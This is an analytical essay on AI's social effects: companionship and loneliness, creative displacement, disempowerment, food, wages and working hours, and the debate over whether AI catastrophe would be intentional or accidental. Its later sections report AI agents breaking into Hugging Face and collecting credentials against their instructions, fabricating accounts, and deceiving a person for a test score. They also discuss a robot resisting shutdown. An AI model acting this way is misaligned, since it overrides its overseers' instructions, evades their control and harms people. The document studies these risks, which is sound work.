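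Longer studies cover ordinary use, but researchers can't randomly assign people to a year of companionship. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, but increased use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and advise caution.

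*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested displacement more directly by surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for conversations with AI characters, and again surveying 439 of them about a year later. Of these, 331 still used chatbots, and the number who described the relationship as companionship had risen from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

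The effect was small. Users whose intensity was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average user and one in the top sixth, spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people on average. Through this reduced contact, their well-being was lower by only about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or whether people turned to chatbots after losing touch with friends. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, and the heaviest users were the least likely to return.

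Averages may hide larger harms and benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. These people would benefit most from companions if companions worked as well as De Freitas and colleagues suggest. Petrova's *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (2026) describes research in which users experienced both effects at once. None of these studies measured love itself, which can decline even when a person feels better.

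### Variety and income in creative work

For art, displacement could mean that people's work becomes more alike, or that fewer people can earn a living from it. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested whether AI makes work more alike in a 2024 experiment with about 300 people, who each wrote a very short story. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories also resembled one another more, even though each writer had a good reason to use the AI.

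In another 2024 study, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee examined more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25% more work, and viewers were about 50% more likely to mark each piece as a favourite. The average novelty of what their pictures showed declined, but the most novel pictures became more novel. A single average is therefore a poor measure of what is happening to art, because a culture could lose variety in its ordinary work while gaining it in its most original work.

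Variety could shrink further as models learn from AI-generated work. Schmer-Galunder cites research by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of other models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original material. Developers can slow this by retaining human work in the training data, as long as people keep making it.

Whether people keep making art depends partly on whether it pays. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, freelancers in writing and other occupations exposed to AI got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Image generators had a similar effect on designers, and having a good record did not reduce the losses. These are short-term figures from one marketplace. Today's models are far more capable, so the present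 effect could be much larger.

A fall in artists' incomes mainly threatens work that takes years of full-time practice, and the influence that comes with a large audience. Art would continue, since people also paint and sing without pay. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before but remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art might likewise flourish in niches while AI supplies most of what people watch and hear.

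### Decisions handed to an assistant

People can also give up some control over their own lives by asking an AI what to think or say. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper counts a person as disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, using a language model to rate each conversation.

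| What the AI may distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

At the rate in the first row, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because a person who regrets following an AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

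Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, sent them word for word and came back for more. A few later wrote that "it wasn't me". In such cases the relationship continues, but one person has handed over to the AI part of what the other values.

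Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. The cause is unclear, since the kinds of people who leave ratings and how openly they talk to an AI may have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. A developer who trained on such ratings would get little warning that users were adopting false beliefs.

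### How people push back

People may resist these changes. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but omit the feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

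Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour protections and political systems, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results. He expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it harms. The expectation of very advanced AI could by itself provoke enough political action to change the technology's course before it arrives, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

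Kulveit and colleagues discuss remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and stronger democratic processes, but they say little about who would fight for them. Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but he does not claim that it will succeed, and he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike works because the employer loses money when workers stay at home. If AI can do their jobs, the employer loses much less, so people's power to resist may be greatest before most of them feel any need to use it.

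A country that kept people in important roles would also show other countries what they had lost and how to recover it, which counts against claim 5. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a country would fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those where people have the least influence. How far it fell behind would depend largely on how much of an advantage delegation brings. In the example of the two companies, if the cautious company grew at 9% instead of 5%, it would have about 43% of their combined business after 30 years, not a fifth.

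### Displacement and changed preferences

People might also choose the change freely. Someone who prefers a companion to a bad marriage, or machine-made music to music made by people, may lose nothing by her own standards. Sharma and colleagues allow for this view, since they do not treat all deference as disempowering. They point out that people who navigate by GPS have lost the skill of steering by the stars without losing control over where they go.

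*Displacement* means that people get less of something they still want, while *preference change* means that they come to want it less. Suppose a woman used to spend three evenings a week with friends and now spends one. If she would still like three, something has displaced the other two. If she now wants only one, her preferences have changed, and it is harder to say whether she has lost anything.

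Free choices by some people can displace what others want. Suppose ten friends meet every week, and each goes only if at least six others do. Four of them get AI companions and stop coming. Each of the remaining six can now expect only five others, so they stay home too, although they want the same things as before. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a person who turns from friends to a chatbot also takes company away from those friends. Their survey could not detect this loss because it did not follow the other people in each user's life.

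A change in preferences is not always a loss either. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have made little sense to many earlier societies, so present preferences are not a neutral standard for judging future ones. But a new preference is more suspect when the company whose product created it profits from it. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with the warmer versions raised people's interest in future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100, without any measurable benefit to their health or social lives.

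An experiment could distinguish displacement from free choice by recording how much time people spend with others and how much they would like to spend. It would have to assign whole groups of friends to have AI companions or go without, because the effects spread among friends. If people spent less time together but wanted as much as before, that would be displacement. If they also wanted less, the researchers could remove the companions for a few months and ask again. If the desire for time together then returned, the companions had probably been suppressing it. If people still preferred their new lives, the case for free choice would be much stronger.

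For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the share of popular culture made by people, and how common close relationships with AI become. These measures are useful warnings, but they capture influence only indirectly. For example, people might make only a tenth of all films but still decide what the rest are about. A more direct measure would be how much laws, products and programmes change when public opinion changes, and whether that response weakens as institutions hand more work to AI.

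## The best case: an end to hunger and drudgery

Long before anyone built an AI, people predicted that machines would bring an age of plenty. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, which takes growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought the struggle to make a living, which had occupied people throughout history, would then be nearly over, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough to share out the remaining work and satisfy people's habit of working.

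In the AI version of this forecast, progress is much faster. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Within five to ten years, they might defeat most diseases and bring about a second Green Revolution, like the twentieth-century jump in crop yields that saved millions from hunger. He thinks the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. At that rate, Keynes's eightfold gain would take 11 to 22 years. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has an interest in hopeful forecasts. But he was describing what could happen if everything went right, and he was less confident that AI would spread wealth than that it would produce inventions.

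Keynes and Amodei rely on much the same sequence. Machines make skilled labour and research cheap, which makes food and services cheap enough for almost everyone to afford. People then no longer need to work much. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that all this has happened and asks what people would do with their lives.

### Cheaper food

AI could make food cheaper by speeding up research into crops, pests and fertilisers. Amodei acknowledges that intelligence cannot speed up everything, because physical experiments take time. Plant breeders, for example, would still have to wait for new wheat to grow.

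If AI made farming cheaper, food bills would also fall by much less than farm costs. UNICEF UK's *UN report* (2026), a summary of the UN's annual study of hunger, attributes 70–75% of what consumers pay to costs that arise after food leaves the farm, such as processing and transport. If AI halved the cost of farming and changed nothing else, food prices would fall by about 12.5–15%. A basic healthy diet cost an average of 4.28 dollars a day in 2025, adjusted for local prices. The saving would cut this to about 3.70, still above the 2021 figure of 3.44. AI might therefore lower food prices more by reducing storage and transport costs than by reducing farm costs.

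Measured gains from digital tools in farming and aid are modest. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach found in a 2019 review that advice sent to farmers' phones raised yields by about 4%. An AI adviser could do better by answering each farmer's own questions, but it could not supply fertiliser to farmers who can't afford it.

During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. It wrongly excluded 9–35% more than a method based on a complete register of households would have, but Togo had no such register.

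Digital services can spread quickly. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. Tractors, cold stores and roads will take much longer to reach everyone who needs them.

### Hunger amid plenty

UNICEF UK reports that about 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, were hungry in 2025, 43 million fewer than in 2022. About 2.69 billion people could not afford a healthy diet. The UN agencies behind the figures expect 510–520 million people to be hungry in 2030, depending on how long the conflict in the Middle East keeps energy and fertiliser expensive.

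The most urgent hunger has less to do with the cost of growing food. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) counts 266 million people in 47 countries and territories who needed urgent help in 2025. The true number was higher, since 18 countries and territories lacked comparable data. Famine struck Gaza and parts of Sudan, mainly because of fighting and restrictions on aid.

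Figures from the Food Security Portal divide these food crises by their main cause.

| Main cause of the crisis | People affected in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 147.4 million | 56% |
| Extreme weather | 87.5 million | 33% |
| Economic shocks | 29.8 million | 11% |

The division is rough, because cheaper food also helps a family fleeing a war if the food can reach them, though better farming technology does not reopen blocked roads.

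The world can also afford more aid. The World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, plans to help 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, because of a funding shortfall (allAfrica, 2026). The plan costs $12.15 billion, or about $134 a person. In January 2026, Amodei put the largest personal fortune at roughly $700 billion, enough to pay for the plan 57 times over. Yet humanitarian aid to the five countries of greatest concern fell by 62% between 2022 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *5 Hunger Hotspots the World Cannot Afford to Ignore in 2027*.

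The economist Amartya Sen explained how people can starve when there is enough food for everyone. In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) uses *entitlement* to mean the range of goods a person can obtain with what she owns, including her ability to work. If that range does not include enough food, she goes hungry even if the shops are full. In a later lecture, *Food entitlement and agricultural production*, he pointed out that the Bangladesh famine of 1974 happened in a year of peak food availability. He also cited the Bengal famine of 1943, though Bowbrick, in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, disputes his figures for Bengal.

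Sen also warned against the opposite mistake of ignoring production, since a failed harvest can ruin farmers and raise prices for everyone else. But more production alone has not ended hunger. By his account, the real prices of major crops fell by nearly 70% over about 25 years, and food production per person rose by about 10%.

Sen's argument is a problem for the best case because most people get food by selling their labour, and AI could lower wages as well as food prices. Suppose a labourer earns $10 a day and feeding one person costs $2, so she can feed five people. If AI halves the price of food but her wage falls to $2, she can feed only two. Sen thought that rich countries avoided famine because of social security, not because people were rich on average. Without social security, he wrote, the unemployment of the early 1980s would have caused widespread starvation in Britain and America.

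### Shorter hours

Nearly a century after Keynes made his forecast, incomes in Britain and the United States have risen four- to eightfold, as he predicted. He had assumed no major war and no large rise in population, but incomes rose this much despite a world war and a fourfold rise in world population. His forecast of working hours was much less accurate. The full-time week in the United States fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, but has since fallen only to about 40. If workers produce six times as much per hour as they did in 1930, they could make a 1930 week's worth of goods in under eight hours.

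People may have preferred new goods to more leisure, in which case nothing has gone wrong. Keynes suggested another reason when he distinguished *absolute needs*, such as food, from *relative needs*, which people satisfy only by doing better than others. He thought relative needs might have no limit. If every family works longer to afford a house on the best street, prices rise and most families still live elsewhere. That would remain true even if AI built more houses.

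Who receives the gains from technology matters too. *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, argues that the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Working hours also differ among rich countries. In 2023 the average German worker worked about 1,340 hours and the average American about 1,800, partly because Germans have longer holidays and more part-time jobs. Technology made shorter hours possible in both countries, but laws, unions and customs affected how much of the gain people took as free time.

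Unpaid work has been just as hard to reduce. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan studied American housework in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Iron stoves saved men from chopping so much wood, but women then cooked more elaborate meals. Washing machines made laundry less exhausting, but families washed clothes more often and stopped sending them out. Men, children and servants had done much of the work that machines saved. Joann Vanek found in 1974 that women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

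Women fared better over the longer run. Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated that between 1900 and 2005, women of prime working age cut their housework and childcare by about 18 hours a week, while men increased theirs by 13. The work became lighter and more evenly shared, but the average adult did not gain much time.

A household robot could break this pattern by doing all of a chore such as laundry, including sorting the clothes and putting them away. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. An employee could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried it that autumn, a remote operator took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. Robots have probably improved since then, but when a robot needs a remote operator, another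 person still has to do the drudgery. A year's rental would also cost about three times the average annual income per person in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Whether wages rise or fall

If AI does most work, the best case depends on how people get an income. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning (2019) showed that new technology raises the average wage in a wide range of economic models, provided that machines get cheaper and no other resource, such as land, holds production back. In other models, such as Korinek and Suh's, wages can eventually collapse. The outcome depends mainly on whether production will always need some work that only people can do.

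Two simple models show how much this assumption matters. In the first, machines can do everything people do, and production also needs land:

output = (people + machines)^0.7 × land^0.3

In the second, every product still needs some human work:

output = machines^0.5 × people^0.5

The number of people and the amount of land stay fixed, and a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. In the first model, the workforce starts with people alone and grows as owners add machines. In the second, only the number of machines grows.

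| Growth in the workforce (first model) or in machines (second model) | Output if machines can replace people | Wages if machines can replace people | Output and wages if people are still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5 times as high | Half as high | 3.2 times as high |
| Hundredfold | 25 times as high | A quarter as high | 10 times as high |

Wages fall in the first model because people compete with machines for a fixed amount of land. If land were unlimited, wages would stay the same. But output also grows more in the first model, so there is more to share. After hundredfold growth, a tax of about 2% of output would prevent poverty by restoring everyone's original income. Preventing extreme inequality by keeping people's original 70% share of output would take a tax of about 69%.

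In 2024 Amodei expected people to remain useful for some time after powerful AI arrived, because if AI did 90% of a job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. He thought this would eventually stop working, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he was more worried that it would happen soon. When machines took over farming, which once employed most Americans, workers moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei doubts that workers will be able to move to new kinds of jobs this time, because AI will also be good at those jobs and developers quickly train it to overcome its weaknesses.

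Some economists reply with *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Amodei answers that the gain may be tiny. If AI can do an hour's work for ten cents, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents for it, and hiring the person may itself cost more than that. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they can earn enough to live on.

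By June 2026 Amodei was warning of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that sharing the benefits would then be harder than producing them. He proposed tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. If demand for labour fell permanently, governments could provide long-term income support, funded by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. Anthropic also announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Fortune (2026).

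A national income scheme would not reach most of the world's hungriest people. Two-thirds of those facing acute hunger live in ten countries, including Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan, while the leading AI companies pay most of their taxes elsewhere. Amodei acknowledges that automation could also make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. Poor countries in East Asia grew rich partly by exporting goods made with low-wage labour, which is less of an advantage when robots can do the same work.

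### Purpose without necessity

Keynes thought that if everyone had enough food, income and free time, people would find this hard, because evolution and habit had prepared them to strive rather than to enjoy life. The rich of his own day discouraged him, because he thought most of them had failed to find a good use for their freedom.

Bostrom takes the problem further in *Deep Utopia*. In what he calls *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid jobs, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In *deep redundancy*, even these efforts lose their practical point. A drug keeps people fit, a device gives them knowledge without study, and a robot looks after children better than their parents can.

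He thinks life could still be very good. People could feel great pleasure, have rich experiences and do things worth doing for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, and would still have ties to other people and to traditions. The philosopher Bernard Suits had reached a similar view in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Suits argued that people in a utopia would spend their time playing games. But he imagined that some would think their lives not worth living if they discovered that their work had only been a game.

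Amodei replies that people still devote their lives to chess and mountaineering, although machines can do better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this seldom bothers them. This is a good answer for people who value skill or achievement, but a weaker one for those who value being needed. Chess players never expected anyone to depend on their games. A nurse who doesn't mind that other nurses are better may still mind a great deal if her patients would recover just as well without her.

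Personal ties could preserve some of this sense of being needed. A man in hospital who wants to see his sister will still want her to visit, even if a robot would be better company. The same preference for human beings could also preserve some paid work for people. Amodei doubts that it will protect many jobs, since some people already prefer talking to AI about their personal problems.

Evidence about people without work is mixed, and no society has experienced deep redundancy. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before and were less active in clubs. They were also very poor, which may explain much of their apathy. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that large lottery prizes made Swedish winners more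 satisfied with their lives for over a decade. Freedom from financial pressure seems to be good for people, at least if they can keep working when they want to and live among others who still need them.

### Technical and political conditions

Amodei's hopeful forecast depends on AI doing what people intend, and the worst-case argument is that it won't. Even if that problem is solved, the best case has other conditions, most of them political.

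| What the best case needs | What kind of problem it is |
|---|---|
| AI systems that pursue what people intend and accept correction | Mainly technical, though competition may lead companies to release systems too early |
| Cheap machines for physical work, including transport and housework | Mainly technical |
| Food that reaches people during wars and droughts | Mainly political, though better forecasts and logistics would help |
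| An income for people whose labour no longer earns one, including in countries without AI companies | Political |
| Shorter hours as output rises | Political and cultural |
| Activities in which people still need one another | Cultural, though the design of AI products affects it |

AI could help with the political conditions by finding compromises or exposing corruption. But Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace and democracy in the way he expects it to favour health, because it can help both sides in a conflict. For example, it could make it easier to monitor a ceasefire or enforce a siege.

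By the time the gains are large enough to pay everyone an income, people may have lost much of their bargaining power. A law passed early could set a tax that rises automatically as wages shrink as a share of the economy. Later governments would still have to keep it, and voters in rich countries would have to agree to send some of the money abroad.

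## Intentional or accidental failure: where AI researchers disagree

Advanced AI could fall short of the best case because it does not do what people intend, or because people misuse it. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and often frame the question as whether a catastrophe would be "intentional". The word is ambiguous because it can refer to the intentions of a system's designers, its users or the system itself.

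### Whose intention

Designers may build a harmful aim into a system, as people who write computer viruses do. Users may use an ordinary system to do harm, for example by having a chatbot write scam messages. A system may also plan harm itself, meaning that its reasoning includes a harmful act as a step towards its goal. It can do this without being conscious or hostile.

Harm that no person intended also takes several forms. A system can skilfully pursue a wrong objective. It can malfunction, performing badly even by the standard of its own objective. Or many people and systems can each act sensibly and still produce a result that none of them would have chosen.

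| Case | Did designers build in a harmful aim? | Did a user aim at harm? | Did the system plan the harmful act? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's paperclip maker | No | No | Yes | Wrong objective, skilfully pursued |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No | No | Yes | Wrong objective, skilfully pursued |
| Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts | No | No | Yes | Wrong objective, skilfully pursued |
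| Small models that consumed far too much | No | No | No sign of it | Probably a malfunction |
| Hacker Opus, trained on tasks that rewarded cheating | Yes, for research | No | Yes | Deliberate design |
| A cult that asks an AI for a deadly virus (hypothetical) | No | Yes | Yes, on request | Misuse |
| People slowly losing influence to AI | No | No | No | Many actors, no one's choice |

Two people may agree about everything that happens in the paperclip story, yet one calls it an accident because the designers didn't intend the outcome, and the other calls it deliberate because the machine did.

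The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify as intentional or accidental. The agents planned it against their instructions, but it also depended on decisions, such as turning off the usual safeguards, made by people who did not want a break-in.

### Ways of classifying the risks

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI could become dangerous into eight pathways, based on the cause and on whether the danger arises before or after deployment.

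| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot to kill people | A hacker reverses a medical system's goal, so that it tries to cause cancer |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | People run an unknown program that they received in a signal from space | A cosmic ray changes one bit in the system's memory |
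| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system seems harmless for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can build in every other fault on purpose. Better engineering would not help, since the machine would be working as planned. This ranking is about how bad each pathway could be, not how likely it is. If only one developer in a million wanted to build such a machine, but nearly all developers sometimes made mistakes, most of the risk could still come from mistakes.

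By 2019, most writers on AI policy used a simpler division into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this draws attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses a system or the system misbehaves. They added *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and conditions under which people build and use a technology. One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. Some historians think their interlocking timetables pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War, although the trains worked properly and nobody misused them.

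Their other main example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

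Structural risks are hard for any one person or company to reduce. If ten companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe by cutting corners, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one of them becomes perfectly careful, the total falls only to about 8.6%, and it may not fall at all if the others take over its customers and work faster.

Sienicki and Sienicki use three overlapping categories. In *AI-driven* risk, the system's own decisions contribute much of the harm. In *AI-enabled* risk, a person supplies the harmful aim and the system makes that person more capable. *Sociotechnical* risk arises from the way people, institutions and machines interact. AI-driven risk does not require malevolence, while in AI-enabled risk the malevolence is the person's, so a system that follows instructions perfectly does not protect against a harmful instruction. They also insist that evidence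 for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the whole path. For example, evidence that a machine would have a reason to avoid shutdown does not show that it would try, or that it would succeed.

### Counting risks and incidents

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to combine such lists. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, classified under a scheme developed from Yampolskiy's. Slattery and colleagues found that 35% of the risks were intentional, 35% were unintentional and the rest were unclear. In the documents, 42% of the risks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to people.

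In these figures, Slattery and colleagues class a risk as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether a person or an AI is pursuing it. If a paperclip machine expected its factories to kill everyone, the deaths would probably be classed as intentional, even though no person wanted them. The percentages also count descriptions of risks, so a risk that appears in 20 documents counts 20 times. The researchers did not try to measure likelihood or severity. The figures therefore do not mean that people would intend a third of AI disasters.

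Records of real incidents give slightly more direct evidence of whether AI failures are intentional or accidental. A team at MIT uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. About half of the reported incidents had an intentional cause, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*. An undated count on the database's own site lists 416 intentional incidents, 560 unintentional ones and 12 others, so 42% were intentional. According to the repository's *Incident timeline*, the intentional share and the share attributed to people both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share due to unreliable systems fell over the same period.

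Much of this rise probably comes from fakes that are easy to make. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reports, and most incidents involving malicious people are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a collection built from news reports, shows a more mixed picture. It groups about 265,000 reports into 54,386 incidents. The most common type was a system that was not capable or reliable enough (20%), followed by cyberattacks and weapons (18%) and fraud (12%).

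The labels that sort AI incidents by cause and intent are imperfect. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which language models classified the causes of ten incidents at least as consistently as two human experts did. The model behind RiskNet labelled intent correctly in 78% of test cases. But better labels would not settle the argument about catastrophe. Thousands of frauds show that people often misuse AI, but they are weak evidence about whether the worst single event would be a misuse. For the same reason, records of accidents at nuclear power stations before 1986 would have been a poor guide to Chernobyl.

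### An objection to both words

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse misleads people about most of the danger. In his view, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who ignored an obvious risk, while "misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He expects people to act out of ordinary selfishness, accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and he compares the result to climate change.

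The US Model Penal Code distinguishes four degrees of fault: aiming at harm, knowing that harm will follow, consciously ignoring a serious risk (recklessness) and failing to notice a risk one should have noticed (negligence). A paperclip machine would fall into the second category, because it would expect people to die without aiming to kill them. A company that thought its product had a 10% chance of killing everyone and built it anyway would seem to be reckless.

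Several people who replied to Krueger defended the word "accident". AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was a better excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wanted a word for cases where a machine kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. In his experience, newcomers assume that any warning about extinction is about villains, even after he has repeatedly told them otherwise.

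Byrnes nevertheless agreed that some failures are neither accidents nor misuse. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AI that does what its generals ask, and everyone dying in the crossfire. Both AIs obey in this scenario, and neither country has to be evil. By then he and Krueger disagreed mainly about what the word "accident" implies, although they also disagreed on a substantive point, whether people could agree never to build such machines.

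### Whether a wish to dominate has to be built in

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the dismissive side's central argument in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people and many other social animals compete for status because evolution favoured those who did. In their view, intelligence is separate from this drive, so an intelligent machine would not want to rule unless someone gave it that desire. LeCun has offered orangutans as an example, since they are clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating each other.

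Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, argued along similar lines in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is a way of reaching goals, and the goals come from somewhere else. This is very close to the orthogonality thesis, the starting point of Bostrom's argument. Pinker infers that a machine need not want power, while Bostrom infers that it need not want people to flourish and may seek power as a means to whatever it does want.

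Stuart Russell made that reply to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. His example was a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and so has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. LeCun answered that only an incompetent designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that designers could add terms to the objective whenever they noticed bad behaviour, as societies add laws.

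To compare the two positions, suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and has a 1% chance of being switched off before it does.

| Robot's plan | Russell's version | With a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the switch | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Lock the person out of the kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LeCun's penalty deters the act it covers, but the robot can get the same result by locking the door. He would presumably add a penalty for that too. Both sides therefore agree that a badly designed robot could resist, but they disagree about whether designers would find the remaining loopholes before a machine did something irreversible. The incentive to resist in this example is also small. A general penalty of more than 0.01 for interfering with people in any way would remove it, if designers could define "interfering"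 and train the robot to avoid it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials, although no one had instructed them to value credentials. In its simplest form, LeCun's argument is that an AI will desire power only if someone builds that desire in. The agents' behavior is evidence against this, though they did not try to dominate anyone. Pinker's second argument is the common-sense objection, and the difficulty with it is that a system can understand what people want without acting on it.

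*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describes both intentional and accidental routes to a catastrophically harmful AI. A person who wanted mass death might give a machine that goal. A machine with a harmless-looking goal might adopt a dangerous one as a means. Competition among AI systems might also favour those best at preserving themselves, much as evolution did in animals. This last route draws on LeCun's own explanation that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and it would not require anyone to program that urge. But developers choose which systems to copy, so selection among machines could also favour obedience, as dog breeding did.

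### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build technology that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on steering and controlling future systems, supported him within minutes and put the risk of extinction over the next decade above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*.

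They argue that a machine much more capable than people would be dangerous even without malice if its goals left people out. In that summer's incidents, models had broken into real computers and deceived a real person for the sake of a test score. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that they are close to systems that can improve themselves without human help, and that they lack a reliable way to keep a superintelligence aligned.

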